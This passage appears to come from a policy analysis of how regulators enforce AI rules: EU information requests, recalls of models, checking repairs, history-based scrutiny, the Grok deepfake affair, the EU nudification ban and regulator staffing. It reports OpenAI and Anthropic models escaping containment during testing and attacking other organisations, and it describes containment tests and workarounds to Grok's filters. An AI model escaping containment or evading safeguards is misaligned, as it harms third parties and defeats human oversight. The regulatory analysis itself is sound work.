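On 11 September, after more reports of OpenAI agents breaking into other organisations' systems, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen points out that the Commission had not previously mentioned a possible recall in connection with specific incidents.

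On 9 October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received formal questions about the July breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models and a separate case in which an Anthropic model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

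The scientific panel helped to write the questions. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the companies were asked to list every case in which a model had escaped containment, say whether any had affected the EU, and explain what they had changed as a result. According to Uuk, the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The request for a complete list is the most useful of these, because a supervisor that knows only about the cases the press reported can't judge whether an escape was a one-off.

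By 6 December, almost five months after the Hugging Face breach, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had only sent requests for information, the first power in the table, and was assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that proceedings could open in December or January. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by September. Anthropic had offered ENISA access to a Mythos model, so the tests do not show that the Commission has used its power to demand access.

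The Commission's main legal difficulty is the Act's exemption for research. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers doubted in October that the Act applied to the incidents, because both happened during tests. Bloomberg's unnamed sources suggested that the incidents could instead count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. The breach would then be the poor risk assessment, and the escape would be evidence of it. As with the duty to report incidents, the argument is stronger when the model that escaped was also on sale.

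### Industry's objections and the call for escalation

CCIA Europe objected to the draft procedure in April 2026, and the final text met some of its objections. The draft gave providers as little as 14 days to answer preliminary findings. CCIA Europe asked for at least four weeks, and up to two months in complex cases. The Commission set a minimum of 21 days. The final text also lets providers comment on the choice of experts, which CCIA Europe had said was missing from the draft, but it keeps the 50-page limit.

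The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, welcomed the draft that others had thought too harsh. Its response, *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), recommended seven improvements to make sure that evaluations would be rigorous and independent.

CCIA Europe is right that switching off logs creates a security problem. Companies use logs to detect intruders, and the Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to protect those models from theft. But the Commission needs to keep its test questions secret. A sealed log that neither the provider nor the Commission could open alone would protect both interests better than no log.

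The association also wants access to the model to be a last resort, after documents have proved inadequate. Under the Act, officials must first find the provider's information insufficient if they are checking compliance, but not if they are investigating a systemic risk. That difference makes sense, because a provider may not have documented a danger it has never looked for.

Another objection is that members of the scientific panel can both raise an alert about a model and evaluate that model for the Commission. Someone who has publicly warned of a danger may be reluctant to report that it was exaggerated. The Commission could address this by excluding only the members who raised the alert from the evaluation.

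Under CCIA Europe's proposal, the Commission could reopen a case only on significant new evidence relevant to the original proceedings. That would give companies certainty, but it fits AI less well, because an update released a year later could undo a remedy without revealing anything new about the original breach.

In an open letter that Uuk summarises, the civil society groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain urged EU leaders to follow the Commission's information requests with the full range of measures, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them. The signatories also asked the EU to build the capacity to verify what companies declare, such as the computing power they use and their own test results.

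The demand for verification is more urgent. The companies answer the Commission's requests with their own accounts of what went wrong and what they changed, and an evaluation is the obvious way to check those accounts. Removing a model from the market based on unverified answers would be hard to defend in court. It might also do little good, since the escapes happened during the companies' own tests and did not depend on sales in Europe.

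### Remedies in China and the United States

Chinese officials can intervene with less procedure. The CAC or one of its local offices can summon a company's managers, tell them what is wrong and set a deadline for fixing it. A summons is not a formal penalty, so it needs no preliminary findings or long exchange of documents. If the talks fail or the fault is serious, the regulator can issue a warning, order the company to correct its service within a set time, or suspend the service. It can also have an app removed from app stores, which quickly stops new downloads but leaves the app on phones that already have it and does not close a service that people use through a website.

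China also regulates how a provider repairs its model. Under Article 14 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), a provider that discovers unlawful content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it, and remove it. The provider must then correct the problem through measures such as further training, and report to the authorities. An earlier draft gave providers three months to prevent the same content from appearing again, but the final version has no such deadline.

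The rule also requires a suitable measure, such as further training, because deleting an answer does not change the model that produced it. Further training is only an example, so a provider may be able to argue that a better filter is enough. A company that calls another firm's model usually cannot retrain it and has to rely on filters or on the model's maker. Retraining can also introduce new faults, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o. The duty applies to unlawful content, which in China includes a good deal of political speech but might not include bad advice about cleaning products.

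The Chinese system is fast, but a company that has received only an informal instruction has no reasoned decision to challenge. Outsiders also cannot tell whether officials asked it to fix a safety fault or to suppress an opinion. The EU's procedure is much slower, but it produces a written case that a court can review.

American attorneys general have to sue, or threaten to sue, to get a remedy. Under consumer-protection law, they can ask a court for civil penalties, money for consumers and an injunction, which is an order to do something or to stop doing it. They generally have to prove an unfair or deceptive practice, so a case may be difficult if the product is dangerous but its maker described it honestly. A lawsuit can take years, during which the company may replace the product several times.

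Settlements are faster and can cover future conduct. In 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, whose generative AI product summarised patients' records for hospitals. The company had advertised a severe error rate below one in 100,000, and the attorney general's investigators concluded that this figure was probably inaccurate. The company denied wrongdoing but agreed to disclose how it calculates such figures and to warn customers about the product's limits. The settlement did not require it to make the summaries more accurate.

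### What it means to recall a model

"Withdrawal" and "recall" come from the law on physical products. The AI Act defines withdrawal as preventing a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, and recall as getting a system back from the organisations that use it, taking it out of service or disabling it. Both definitions refer to AI systems, but Article 93 applies the terms to models, so the Commission will have to work out case by case what they mean for a model.

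Orders to withdraw or restrict a model are easiest to apply to a hosted model, which runs on computers that the provider controls, so the provider can switch it off or block users in one country. In March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after adding privacy information and a way for people to object to the use of their data for training.

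A regulator may not need to remove the whole model. It could order the provider to return to an earlier version, turn off web access or stop accepting new customers. The provider can return to an earlier version only if it has kept one that works, which is another reason to make providers keep the last version that passed its tests. Returning to an earlier version may also bring back faults that later updates had fixed.

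A European recall would not protect anyone from a model that the company still uses internally. OpenAI's agents took over a German-language wiki although the wiki's owners had not bought them, and an order covering only the European market would not have prevented this. Officials would need to order changes to how the company confines and monitors its models, which is closer to the "mitigation" that Article 93 mentions. Whether the Commission can order this for an unreleased model depends on the dispute about the research exemption.

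Recalling a model affects many more companies when other firms have built products on it. If the Commission restricted an OpenAI model, the Danish travel agency's booking assistant would stop working even though the agency had done nothing wrong. CCIA Europe warns that interim measures could affect a broad range of such products. A sudden loss could be dangerous if, for example, a hospital relies on the product and has no replacement ready.

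Unless the danger is immediate, the order should therefore allow a transition. The regulator could ask the provider for a list of affected customers, find out which run critical services and give those a short extension under closer monitoring. Customers can also prepare. Cornelißen advises software developers to build products that let them change models through a setting, and project managers to try out a second supplier in advance. Switching still carries risk because the new model has its own faults, and the firm has to test the product again.

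A partial fix can miss some of these products. Providers often let business customers stay on an older version of a model so that their software keeps behaving the same way. If the provider repairs only the newest version, those customers keep the fault, and a regulator that tests the public chatbot won't detect it. An order should therefore name every version it covers.

A developer can't effectively recall published weights, because it can't disable the copies people have downloaded or find out who has them. When Italy's data-protection authority acted against the Chinese company DeepSeek over its chatbot in January 2025, the order applied to the company's handling of Italian users' data. People could still download the weights of DeepSeek's R1 model and run them on their own computers.

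A regulator can still reduce the number of copies in use by ordering the developer to stop distributing the weights, asking hosting platforms to remove them, and requiring commercial services in its territory to stop using them. Platforms can recognise an exact copy by its digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file, but even a tiny alteration to the file changes the code. The developer can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it, and people who want the dangerous capability will keep the old one. These measures mainly affect companies that obey the law. For a model that could help someone build a weapon, they would come too late, so publishing the weights needs more scrutiny beforehand than releasing a hosted model does.

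### Checking that a fix works

A provider can appear to fix a reported fault by blocking the exact question that the regulator sent. That changes almost nothing for users, who will word the question differently, misspell it, spread it over several messages or upload a photograph of the two bottles. The regulator therefore needs to know whether the provider has also fixed the fault for other versions of the question.

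The official in the cleaning-advice case could find out by withholding some of the questions. Suppose the official prepares 2,000 Polish wordings, gives the provider a random half and keeps the rest secret. Before the repair, the chatbot fails on 4 per cent, or about 40 in each half. If, after the repair, it fails on none of the questions the provider has seen but on 35 of the secret ones, the provider has blocked particular wordings. If it fails on none of the secret questions either, the failure rate for questions like these is probably below 0.3 per cent. The official can use a secret set only once, because the provider may be able to read the questions as they arrive.

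Other checks look for different weaknesses in the repair.

| Check | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Run the questions on a stored copy of the faulty version | The test no longer detects the original fault |
| Ask about other dangers that the same filter should catch | The provider has misunderstood the cause |
| Ask harmless questions about cleaning | The chatbot now refuses reasonable requests |
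| Test the app, the programming interface and older versions | The repair has not reached every user |
| Repeat the test after later updates | A new version has brought the fault back |

A regulator can test the provider's explanation by asking the system about other dangers. If the new filter failed because nobody had tested it in Polish, it probably also missed dangerous Polish questions about medicines or gas heaters. If the answers to those questions were already safe before the repair, the failure may have another cause. If they were dangerous and still are, the provider has fixed one topic without fixing the filter.

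Testing harmless questions matters because a chatbot that refuses everything would pass a test that measures only dangerous answers. Suppose the chatbot used to answer 480 of 500 ordinary questions about cleaning and now answers only 300. It may have stopped giving dangerous answers, but it has also stopped giving safe advice to people who need it, and some of them will look for it in less reliable places.

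The kind of repair also affects how long it lasts. A filter or a new instruction is quick to install, but the model can still produce the dangerous answer, which may reappear if someone gets round the filter or the provider replaces it. Further training changes the model itself, but takes longer and can alter its behaviour on unrelated subjects. It is often sensible to accept a filter as an emergency measure and set a later deadline for a more lasting repair. The regulator can usually leave the method to the provider, as long as the order states the required result, the versions covered, the test date and the maximum failure rate allowed. Otherwise the two sides may disagree about whether the provider has complied.

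The incidents the Commission is examining need a different kind of check, because the fault lay in how the companies confined their models. A written reply can show that a company has adopted a new procedure, but not that the procedure works. Officials could place a harmless program in the test environment and have it try to contact a server they control. If the server receives a message, the containment has failed. They could also time how quickly the company's staff notice the attempt and shut the program down. Passing this test would be only limited evidence of safety, since a capable model may find a route that a simple program would never try, so skilled human testers, helped by other AI models, should also try to get out.

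The Commission also has to check whether the companies' lists of escapes are complete. It could compare them with escapes that outsiders discovered independently. If outsiders knew of ten escapes at a company and its list contained eight of them, the company would appear to be recording about 80 per cent. If the list contained 40 escapes in all, that would suggest a true total of about 50. This estimate assumes that the company is equally likely to record an escape whether or not outsiders found it. A company that learns of some escapes from outsiders will record those more reliably than the rest, so the true total would probably be higher. If the Commission closed a case because of an incomplete list, it could reopen the case when the missing escapes came to light.

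## How a finding changes later scrutiny and the rules

A finding can matter long after the provider has repaired the fault. The regulator may inspect that provider more often or fine it more heavily next time, which is known as history-based scrutiny. Legislators and regulators may also change the rules for every provider. In the invented cleaning-advice case, the early review is a small example of history-based scrutiny, and the possible language test is a small example of a rule change.

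### Harrington's two groups

In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington proposed an explanation for why American firms often complied with pollution law even though enforcement was weak. According to *Regulatory dealing*, a later paper on the same problem, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rarely pursued the violations it saw, and a firm that it did pursue could expect a penalty much smaller than the cost of complying. Harrington's explanation was that a violation exposes a firm to stricter treatment afterwards, as well as to a fine.

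Suppose that complying costs a firm 10 per period and that the highest fine the law allows is 50. If the regulator inspects each firm in 10 per cent of periods, the expected fine for not complying is 0.1 × 50 = 5 per period. This is less than the cost of complying, so no firm complies.

Now suppose the regulator divides the firms into a trusted group and a watched group. It inspects trusted firms 5 per cent of the time and never fines them, but moves any violator it catches to the watched group. It inspects watched firms 20 per cent of the time and fines violators the full 50. A watched firm that passes an inspection returns to the trusted group.

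A watched firm that keeps violating stays watched and pays an expected fine of 0.2 × 50 = 10 in every period. Complying also costs 10 per period, but only until the next inspection, which comes after five periods on average. The firm can then violate as a trusted firm for an average of 20 periods before an inspector catches it. Because it pays for compliance in only 5 of every 25 periods, its average compliance cost is 2 per period, so watched firms comply.

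At any time a fifth of the firms are in the watched group, and the average inspection rate is (0.8 × 5) + (0.2 × 20) = 8 per cent. The regulator carries out fewer inspections than before and gets a fifth of the firms to comply, without collecting a fine.

The regulator could do better still by inspecting watched firms less often. If it inspects them only 10 per cent of the time, they stay in the watched group for ten periods on average, so a third of all firms are in it at any time. A firm that complies while watched pays an average of 3.3 per period, and one that always violates pays 5. The inspection rate that had no effect when applied to everyone is now enough to make watched firms comply, if they care about future costs as much as present ones.

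| Regime | Share of firms complying | Average inspection rate | A firm's average cost per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every firm inspected 10% of the time | 0% | 10% | 5 |
| Trusted firms 5%, watched firms 20% | 20% | 8% | 2 |
| Trusted firms 5%, watched firms 10% | 33% | 6.7% | 3.3 |

In both two-group regimes, most firms are still breaking the rule at any given moment. The scheme makes a small budget go further, but it suits only violations that the public can tolerate for a while.

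The result also depends on what the regulator knows. Harrington assumed identical firms with known compliance costs. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, shows that the result does not always hold when costs are uncertain and only the firm knows its own. *Regulatory dealing* offers a rival explanation for the puzzle, in which the agency tolerates some violations to get better compliance elsewhere.

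*An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants moved between two groups with different inspection rates and fines. Compliance changed less sharply than the theory predicted, which the researchers attribute to people's limited ability to work out the best strategy. A regulator should therefore not set its inspection rates at the exact point where the theory predicts that firms will start to comply.

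### Evidence from American air pollution

The best evidence that basing scrutiny on compliance history works comes from air-pollution enforcement. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) examines how the EPA designates some plants, including repeat offenders, as "high priority violators" and inspects and fines them more.

Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer's 2018 working paper describes a large oil refinery in Texas that had committed only minor violations until 2011. That year somebody closed a valve that should have stayed open, a pipeline leaked benzene and other pollutants, and the refinery became a high priority violator. When it had another minor release in 2012, similar to the earlier ones, that status doubled the fine. More releases and higher fines followed until the refinery made two investments in pollution control, including better monitoring equipment.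 It returned to ordinary scrutiny in 2013.

Comparing plants by status would not show whether escalation works. High priority violators broke the rules most often, but plants get that status by committing frequent or serious violations. The researchers also could not ask the EPA to suspend escalation for a few years, so they simulated what would happen if it did.

The researchers used records from 2007 to 2013 on almost every plant in highly polluting industries, with more than 2.3 million observations, each covering one plant in one quarter. From these they estimated how regulators treat plants with different histories. They then worked out what costs of investments, inspections, fines and high priority status would explain the plants' actual investment decisions. With those costs, they could simulate how plants would invest under other systems of fines.

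In the simplest version of the model, high priority status hurts a plant as much as an extra fine of $10,900 per quarter, possibly because it damages the plant's local reputation. Investing in pollution control is equivalent to a fine of $480,000. In a version that lets costs differ between plants, the equivalent fine is between $218,000 and $450,000 for 96 per cent of them. The table shows what happens in that version when the fines change. The figures on damage and fines without escalation come from the published article, and the rest come from the working paper, whose estimates differ slightly.

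| Simulated change | Result |
|---|---|
| Same fines for all violators, total fines unchanged | Pollution damage rises by 164%, inspections by 120%, and there are nearly 23 times as many high priority violators |
| Same fines for all violators, pollution damage unchanged | Total fines rise by 519% |
| Fines in proportion to the damage, total pollution unchanged | Total fines rise by 413% |
| Fines that escalate more steeply than now | Little change in pollution |

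Escalation saves so much because it reserves high fines for plants with a record of unresolved problems. These fines give the plants a reason to invest, and most invest before they have to pay many of them. A high fine for a first accident would punish a plant before it had a chance to make repairs. The small effect of steeper escalation suggests that the existing system already captures most of the benefit.

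These results come from simulations, so they depend on the model's assumptions. The researchers assumed that plants understand how the regulator will treat them and plan accordingly, but Cason and Gangadharan's experiment gives some reason to doubt this. They also did not model the EPA's goals, so they could not say how the agency would adapt if Congress took escalation away. The effects would still be substantial if their true size were half the estimate.

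### Which assumptions fail for a handful of AI providers

Harrington's regulator saves money by leaving most firms alone most of the time. That makes little sense with a handful of frontier companies, because officials can follow them all at once. A company's record can still affect how thoroughly officials examine it. One with a poor record might have to give them access to its weights after every major update, while one with a good record might only have to answer written questions.

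The two-group scheme fits the much larger market for products built on other companies' models. No authority can test all of these products thoroughly every month, so a record of past violations would help officials choose which to revisit.

Both studies also assume that inspectors can usually recognise a violation, which is harder with a chatbot. Suppose an inspection in the original example detects only half of all violations and mistakes the rest for compliance. Complying while watched now costs a firm an average of 1.1 per period. A firm that always violates is in the watched group a fifth of the time, where its expected fine is 0.2 × 0.5 × 50 = 5, so it pays an average of 1 per period. Violating is now cheaper than complying, so no firm complies. A regulator with imperfect tests should therefore require several clean results before it trusts a provider again. If the tests make unrelated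 errors, a violator with a 50 per cent chance of passing one test has a one-in-eight chance of passing three.

A refinery also stays much the same from one year to the next, whereas faults in version 12 of a chatbot may be a poor guide to version 13. The company's working practices carry over between versions. In July 2025, faulty instructions led xAI's chatbot Grok to post antisemitic remarks, and about five months later people were using it to undress women in photographs. A regulator that had recorded the July case as a hate speech problem would have had no reason to look at image editing. If it had recorded weak checks before release, it might have asked what xAI had tested before launching its next feature.

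The polluting plants also had a fairly clear way to leave the watched group, because the law requires them to match the best available pollution-control technology. AI developers have no such standard for many risks. If a regulator orders a provider to improve but sets no measurable target, the provider could remain under close scrutiny indefinitely and would then have little reason to try to improve.

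Some AI risks are too serious for a scheme that forgives first violations. Moving a company to a watched group would be too weak a response to its first escaped model or first leak of dangerous weapons advice. Regulators should use history-based scrutiny for small, repairable faults and respond strongly to serious ones the first time.

A provider that expects a year of extra inspections for each fault it discloses will be tempted to stay silent, and the regulator would lose its best source of information. When assessing a provider's record, the regulator should therefore count faults that the provider hid, or failed to repair by the agreed date, much more heavily than those it reported promptly.

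European and British regulators already use parts of this approach with online platforms. Under the Digital Services Act, fines depend partly on whether the infringement has recurred. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) criticises Meta for not learning from experience, because the risk of scam advertisements had stayed largely unchanged through the company's first four annual risk reports. In May 2026, the British communications regulator Ofcom got X to commit to new measures against illegal hate and terrorist content and to send performance data every quarter for a year. This arrangement ends on a fixed date, so X, unlike members of Harrington's watched group, cannot shorten it by performing well. X met its targets for reviewing complaints in the first quarter, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog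 warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Ofcom said it remained concerned about such content, however, so speed alone was evidently a poor measure of the problem.

### The Grok image affair

Findings can also lead to new rules, and the clearest example so far concerns sexualised images made with Grok. *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*, by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, dates the first reports to late 2025. Users of X asked Grok to remove the clothes from photographs of real people, including children, and the results appeared publicly on the platform.

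The scale became clear within weeks. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* cites estimates by the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok published at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

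Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation a week later. In a February update, Ofcom (2026) explained that Britain's Online Safety Act covers a chatbot only if it lets users share content with one another, searches several websites or databases, or can produce pornography. Ofcom had the power to investigate the spread of images on X, but not the creation of illegal images by xAI's separate Grok service. The data-protection regulator opened its own investigation into both companies on the day of the update. The technology secretary had already told a parliamentary committee in early December 2025 that the government would look at how to regulate chatbots.

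The European Commission opened its case under the Digital Services Act on 26 January. According to its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), it is mainly examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its platform, and whether X sent the Commission a special risk assessment before launching Grok's features. The Act requires this for changes that critically affect a platform's risks. X also had to keep its internal records on Grok until at least the end of 2026, according to Brussels Signal's *EC opens formal investigation into Musk’s Grok after sexualised pics go viral* (2026).

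xAI announced technical restrictions in January, but they did not end the problem. In June, Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) relayed an investigation by Wired, which found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's own website. Guides to getting round the restrictions were circulating openly. The News International also cites a finding by Reuters that Grok still produced sexualised images after users said that the person had not consented.

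In February, Ofcom announced that its researchers would test X and Grok using accounts and devices it controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert. By October it had found that some accounts with unverified ages could still see pornography on X in certain conditions, and X fixed this immediately. The fault had little to do with Grok, but it shows why officials who open a case should look beyond the original complaint.

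Ofcom last updated the British case on 14 October, in *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It has dropped the child-protection part for now and is concentrating on illegal content. It had not yet issued provisional findings and promised another update before the end of the year. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

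The Commission had not reached a decision either when Vergnolle wrote on 3 December, more than ten months after it opened the case. Vergnolle's research offers some evidence the Commission could use. X has published three annual risk reports, and none of them assessed Grok. One described child sexual abuse material as a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread as a low risk. Vergnolle also examined the corporate and technical links between X and Grok, and concluded that each of Grok's three variants is either part of X's service or closely enough related that X should have assessed it. That conclusion would count against X if it argued that Grok is a separate product from another company.

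### From the affair to the EU ban

EU legislators acted faster than the investigators. The European Commission had proposed amending the AI Act to make it easier for businesses to follow, mainly by postponing deadlines. In March 2026, after the Grok affair had been in the news for months, members of the European Parliament asked to add a ban on "nudifier" systems, as the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* reports. Parliament and the member states agreed on the text in May, only five months after the Commission's proposal, according to the Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026). The ban took effect on 2 December 2026.

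*EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (Law Society of Ireland, 2026) lists three situations in which the ban applies. A company may not sell a system whose purpose is to create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, nor one that lacks reasonable safety measures against such use. Deployers may not use a system to create such content. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the highest fine as €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The limit under the Digital Services Act is 6 per cent.

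The evidence that the affair led to the ban is circumstantial but fairly strong. A bill meant to loosen the rules acquired a new prohibition within months of the scandal. The ban also includes a provision on missing safety measures, which it would not have needed if it were aimed only at specialised "nudify" apps, because those apps exist for the forbidden purpose. The provision matters for general tools such as Grok, whose makers can say that they intended something else.

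The affair was not enough by itself. It happened to break just as a suitable bill was starting its way through Parliament, whereas a new law proposed in January 2026 would probably have taken years. The ban also had a determined sponsor in the Irish MEP Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators. In the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a notice on the June vote, McNamara says that Parliament "fought for the ban". Specialised nudification apps were also a target, and a ban on those might have come eventually without Grok. The affair most likely explains why the EU acted in 2026 and why the ban extends to general-purpose products.

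Companies now have to work out what "reasonable" means. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of adequate safeguards. The Commission has published draft guidelines, but the consultation on them runs until 8 January 2027 (Techkoll, *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag*, 2026), so the ban applied without final guidance for at least its first month.

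An official could test a provider's safeguards by uploading photographs of adult volunteers, telling the system they have not consented, and trying the published workarounds. Testing for child sexual abuse material is much harder. In Britain, for example, possessing such images is a crime even if software made them, so testers would need specific legal authority or would have to test indirectly, such as by checking whether the system refuses the request before it generates anything.

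### Modifying the rules before assessing them

Baldwin and Black (2007), in *Really responsive regulation*, provide a way to judge this sequence of events. They argue that regulators should respond to a firm's attitude, but also to how the firm works and thinks, the institutions around the regulator, the different logics of regulatory tools, how well the whole regime performs, and changes in any of these. They divide enforcement into five tasks: detecting bad behaviour, developing a response, enforcing it, assessing whether it worked, and modifying it. The table applies these to the Grok affair.

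| Task | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Users and the press reported the images | The same reports led Ofcom to contact X |
| Developing a response | The Commission opened a case under the Digital Services Act | Ofcom opened a case and planned its own tests |
| Enforcing | No decision by early December | No provisional findings by mid-October |
| Assessing | Vergnolle and the press found weaknesses, but the Commission has yet to rule | Ofcom is still gathering evidence on illegal content |
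| Modifying | A new ban applies from 2 December | Ofcom narrowed its case, but the gap on separate chatbots was still open in February |

The EU changed its rules before anyone had officially assessed the old ones, even though the right remedy depends on what the investigation finds. If X ignored a clear duty to assess Grok, the remedy is a fine. If the Digital Services Act leaves it unclear whether Grok counts as part of X, the Commission can settle the point in its decision. There is an obvious need for a new rule only if X did everything the law required and the images still spread.

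Vergnolle therefore asks whether Europe should add provisions when it could enforce the existing ones more vigorously. This is a good objection in the case of the images on X, because X already had to assess illegal content and the harm it could do to women and children. A second prohibition will not help if officials take a year to enforce either one.

The objection is weaker for services outside the big platforms. The Commission's case concerns Grok's use on X, whereas Wired found images on Grok's own website. A small nudification site is far too small for the Digital Services Act to require it to assess systemic risks. The ban covers all of these and puts the duty on the company that makes the system, before anyone has uploaded a photograph. Waiting for the investigation to finish would also have left victims without that protection for at least another year, because legislators could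 not have counted on another suitable bill.

### Do rules built on scandals fit only the last case?

A scandal draws attention to one kind of harm, so the resulting rule may not cover others. The EU ban covers realistic images, video, audio and similar material, but only if the content is sexual or intimate. It does not cover an AI system that makes convincing videos of a real person taking bribes or beating a child, although such videos could damage the person's life just as badly.

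The ban may not even fully cover the last case. The text Jarovsky quotes refers to a person's "intimate parts" and to "sexually explicit activities". On a narrow reading, a picture that puts a real woman in underwear and a suggestive pose shows neither, though she would probably find it degrading. The final guidelines could settle how far the definition extends.

A broader rule might have required every provider to test for foreseeable misuse before releasing a tool that alters pictures of real people. It would also have covered the bribery video, but officials and companies would have argued about what was foreseeable. X had a similarly broad duty to assess its risks, and it filed three reports without mentioning Grok. A narrow ban is easier to enforce because an official can show a breach with a few dozen test images. It also suits this harm because few people dispute that digitally undressing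 strangers is wrong.

Regulators can reduce the risk of tailoring their response too closely to the last case by finding out how common the fault is before they choose a remedy. If they run the same test on every large provider and only one fails, that provider needs closer scrutiny, but if most fail, the rules need to change. The Grok affair involved both kinds of problem. Brussels Signal noted that other major AI providers applied stricter filters, and Vergnolle cites reports that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of users. This suggests a problem with one company, for which history-based scrutiny is the natural response. The market for specialised nudification sites is a wider problem that extra inspections of xAI would not address.

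Officials could also ask which check would have caught the fault, and whether it would catch others. In this case, a short misuse test before image editing launched would very likely have caught it. The same kind of test would be just as useful for voice cloning or video, and a regulator could put it into guidance without waiting for a new law or another scandal.

The ban will also need assessing. On 3 December, the day after it took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge a law, but the figure is a useful baseline. If the same check gives a similar result next summer, the EU will need better enforcement more than another prohibition. National authorities would have to do much of that enforcement, because many of these sites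 probably fall outside the AI Office's remit.

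## Whether regulators have the staff, access and time

Before a national authority can act against the nudification sites that are still online, its government has to set it up, fund it and hire people who understand the technology. Supervisory capacity consists of staff, technical access, legal reach and speed. The number of qualified staff per supervised company is a fair measure of staffing, and the number of current models that officials have tested themselves is a fair measure of access. Legal reach depends on whether an order binds the company and survives in court. Speed is the time between the first sign of a fault and a change in the product. An authority can fail because it is weak in just one of these areas.

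### The people available

Only two of the AI Office's six teams mainly enforce the AI Act. The table combines figures a Commission official gave Soares in July 2026 with figures from *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026).

| Body or proposal | Staff |
|---|---|
| AI Office, all six teams | 145 |
| Its AI safety team | 38 |
| Its regulation and compliance team | 34 |
| Extra AI Office posts proposed for 2027 | 38 |
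| Safety team, as the code of practice's lead drafters proposed | 100 |
| Everyone working on the AI Act, as the same drafters proposed | 200 |
| Germany's national authority, in a draft law of September 2025 | 100 |
| METR, a private organisation that tests models | 30 |

Reports differ on how many people enforce the EU AI Act because some count only one of two teams. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) counts only the unit that evaluates models, while Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counts 71 people across both teams. Additional posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Eight think tanks have asked for 160 enforcement staff by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026).

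In 2014, the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 staff for each of the largest banks. At that rate, the AI Office's entire safety team could cover two companies. Covering five would take 75 to 100 people, close to the number the code's drafters wanted for that team.

Gardhouse and colleagues use METR to make a similar point: it needs 30 people even though it studies little besides the risks of AI agents. This comparison is looser, because METR invents new tests, and a regulator can often reuse them or hire outside experts.

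Pay makes recruitment harder. Gardhouse and colleagues compare annual base pay for senior technical jobs:

- $52,000 to $109,000 at the AI Office;
- $126,000 to $175,000 at Britain's AI Security Institute;
- $200,000 to $340,000 at METR;
- $241,000 to $422,000 in the European offices of leading AI companies, before shares.

EU officials pay EU tax instead of national income tax and often receive allowances, so the gap in take-home pay is probably smaller. But the British institute is also a public body, and its lowest salary on this list is higher than the AI Office's highest. The Commission's slow hiring and the pressure to balance staff from different member states have also left posts empty, including senior ones.

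The British institute has priority access to national supercomputers, but it is unclear where the AI Office will get the computing power for large tests. Renting it from a commercial cloud company could be a security risk when testing a dangerous model. In the United States, states have given much of the work to existing bodies such as California's Office of Emergency Services, so it is hard to tell how much of those bodies' capacity is for AI.

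National authorities in the EU started further behind. In March 2026, seven months after the deadline, Marcelin found eight of 27 contact points on the Commission's list. Some of the governments not listed may have chosen an authority without notifying the Commission. The eight that were listed were not necessarily ready, because a government can name an office without funding it. Even Germany's 100 posts would not all go to enforcement, because the authority would also run a regulatory sandbox and a help desk for companies. The Commission and national authorities are competing for the same few specialists.

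### An out-of-date view of AI agents

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act relies too heavily on reports that providers make before a product reaches the market. A company notifies the AI Office when it expects a model it is training to cross the threshold for systemic risk. If it has signed the code of practice, it also submits a framework for handling risks and, by the time of release, a report on the finished model. Much of this information describes the model before customers have used it.

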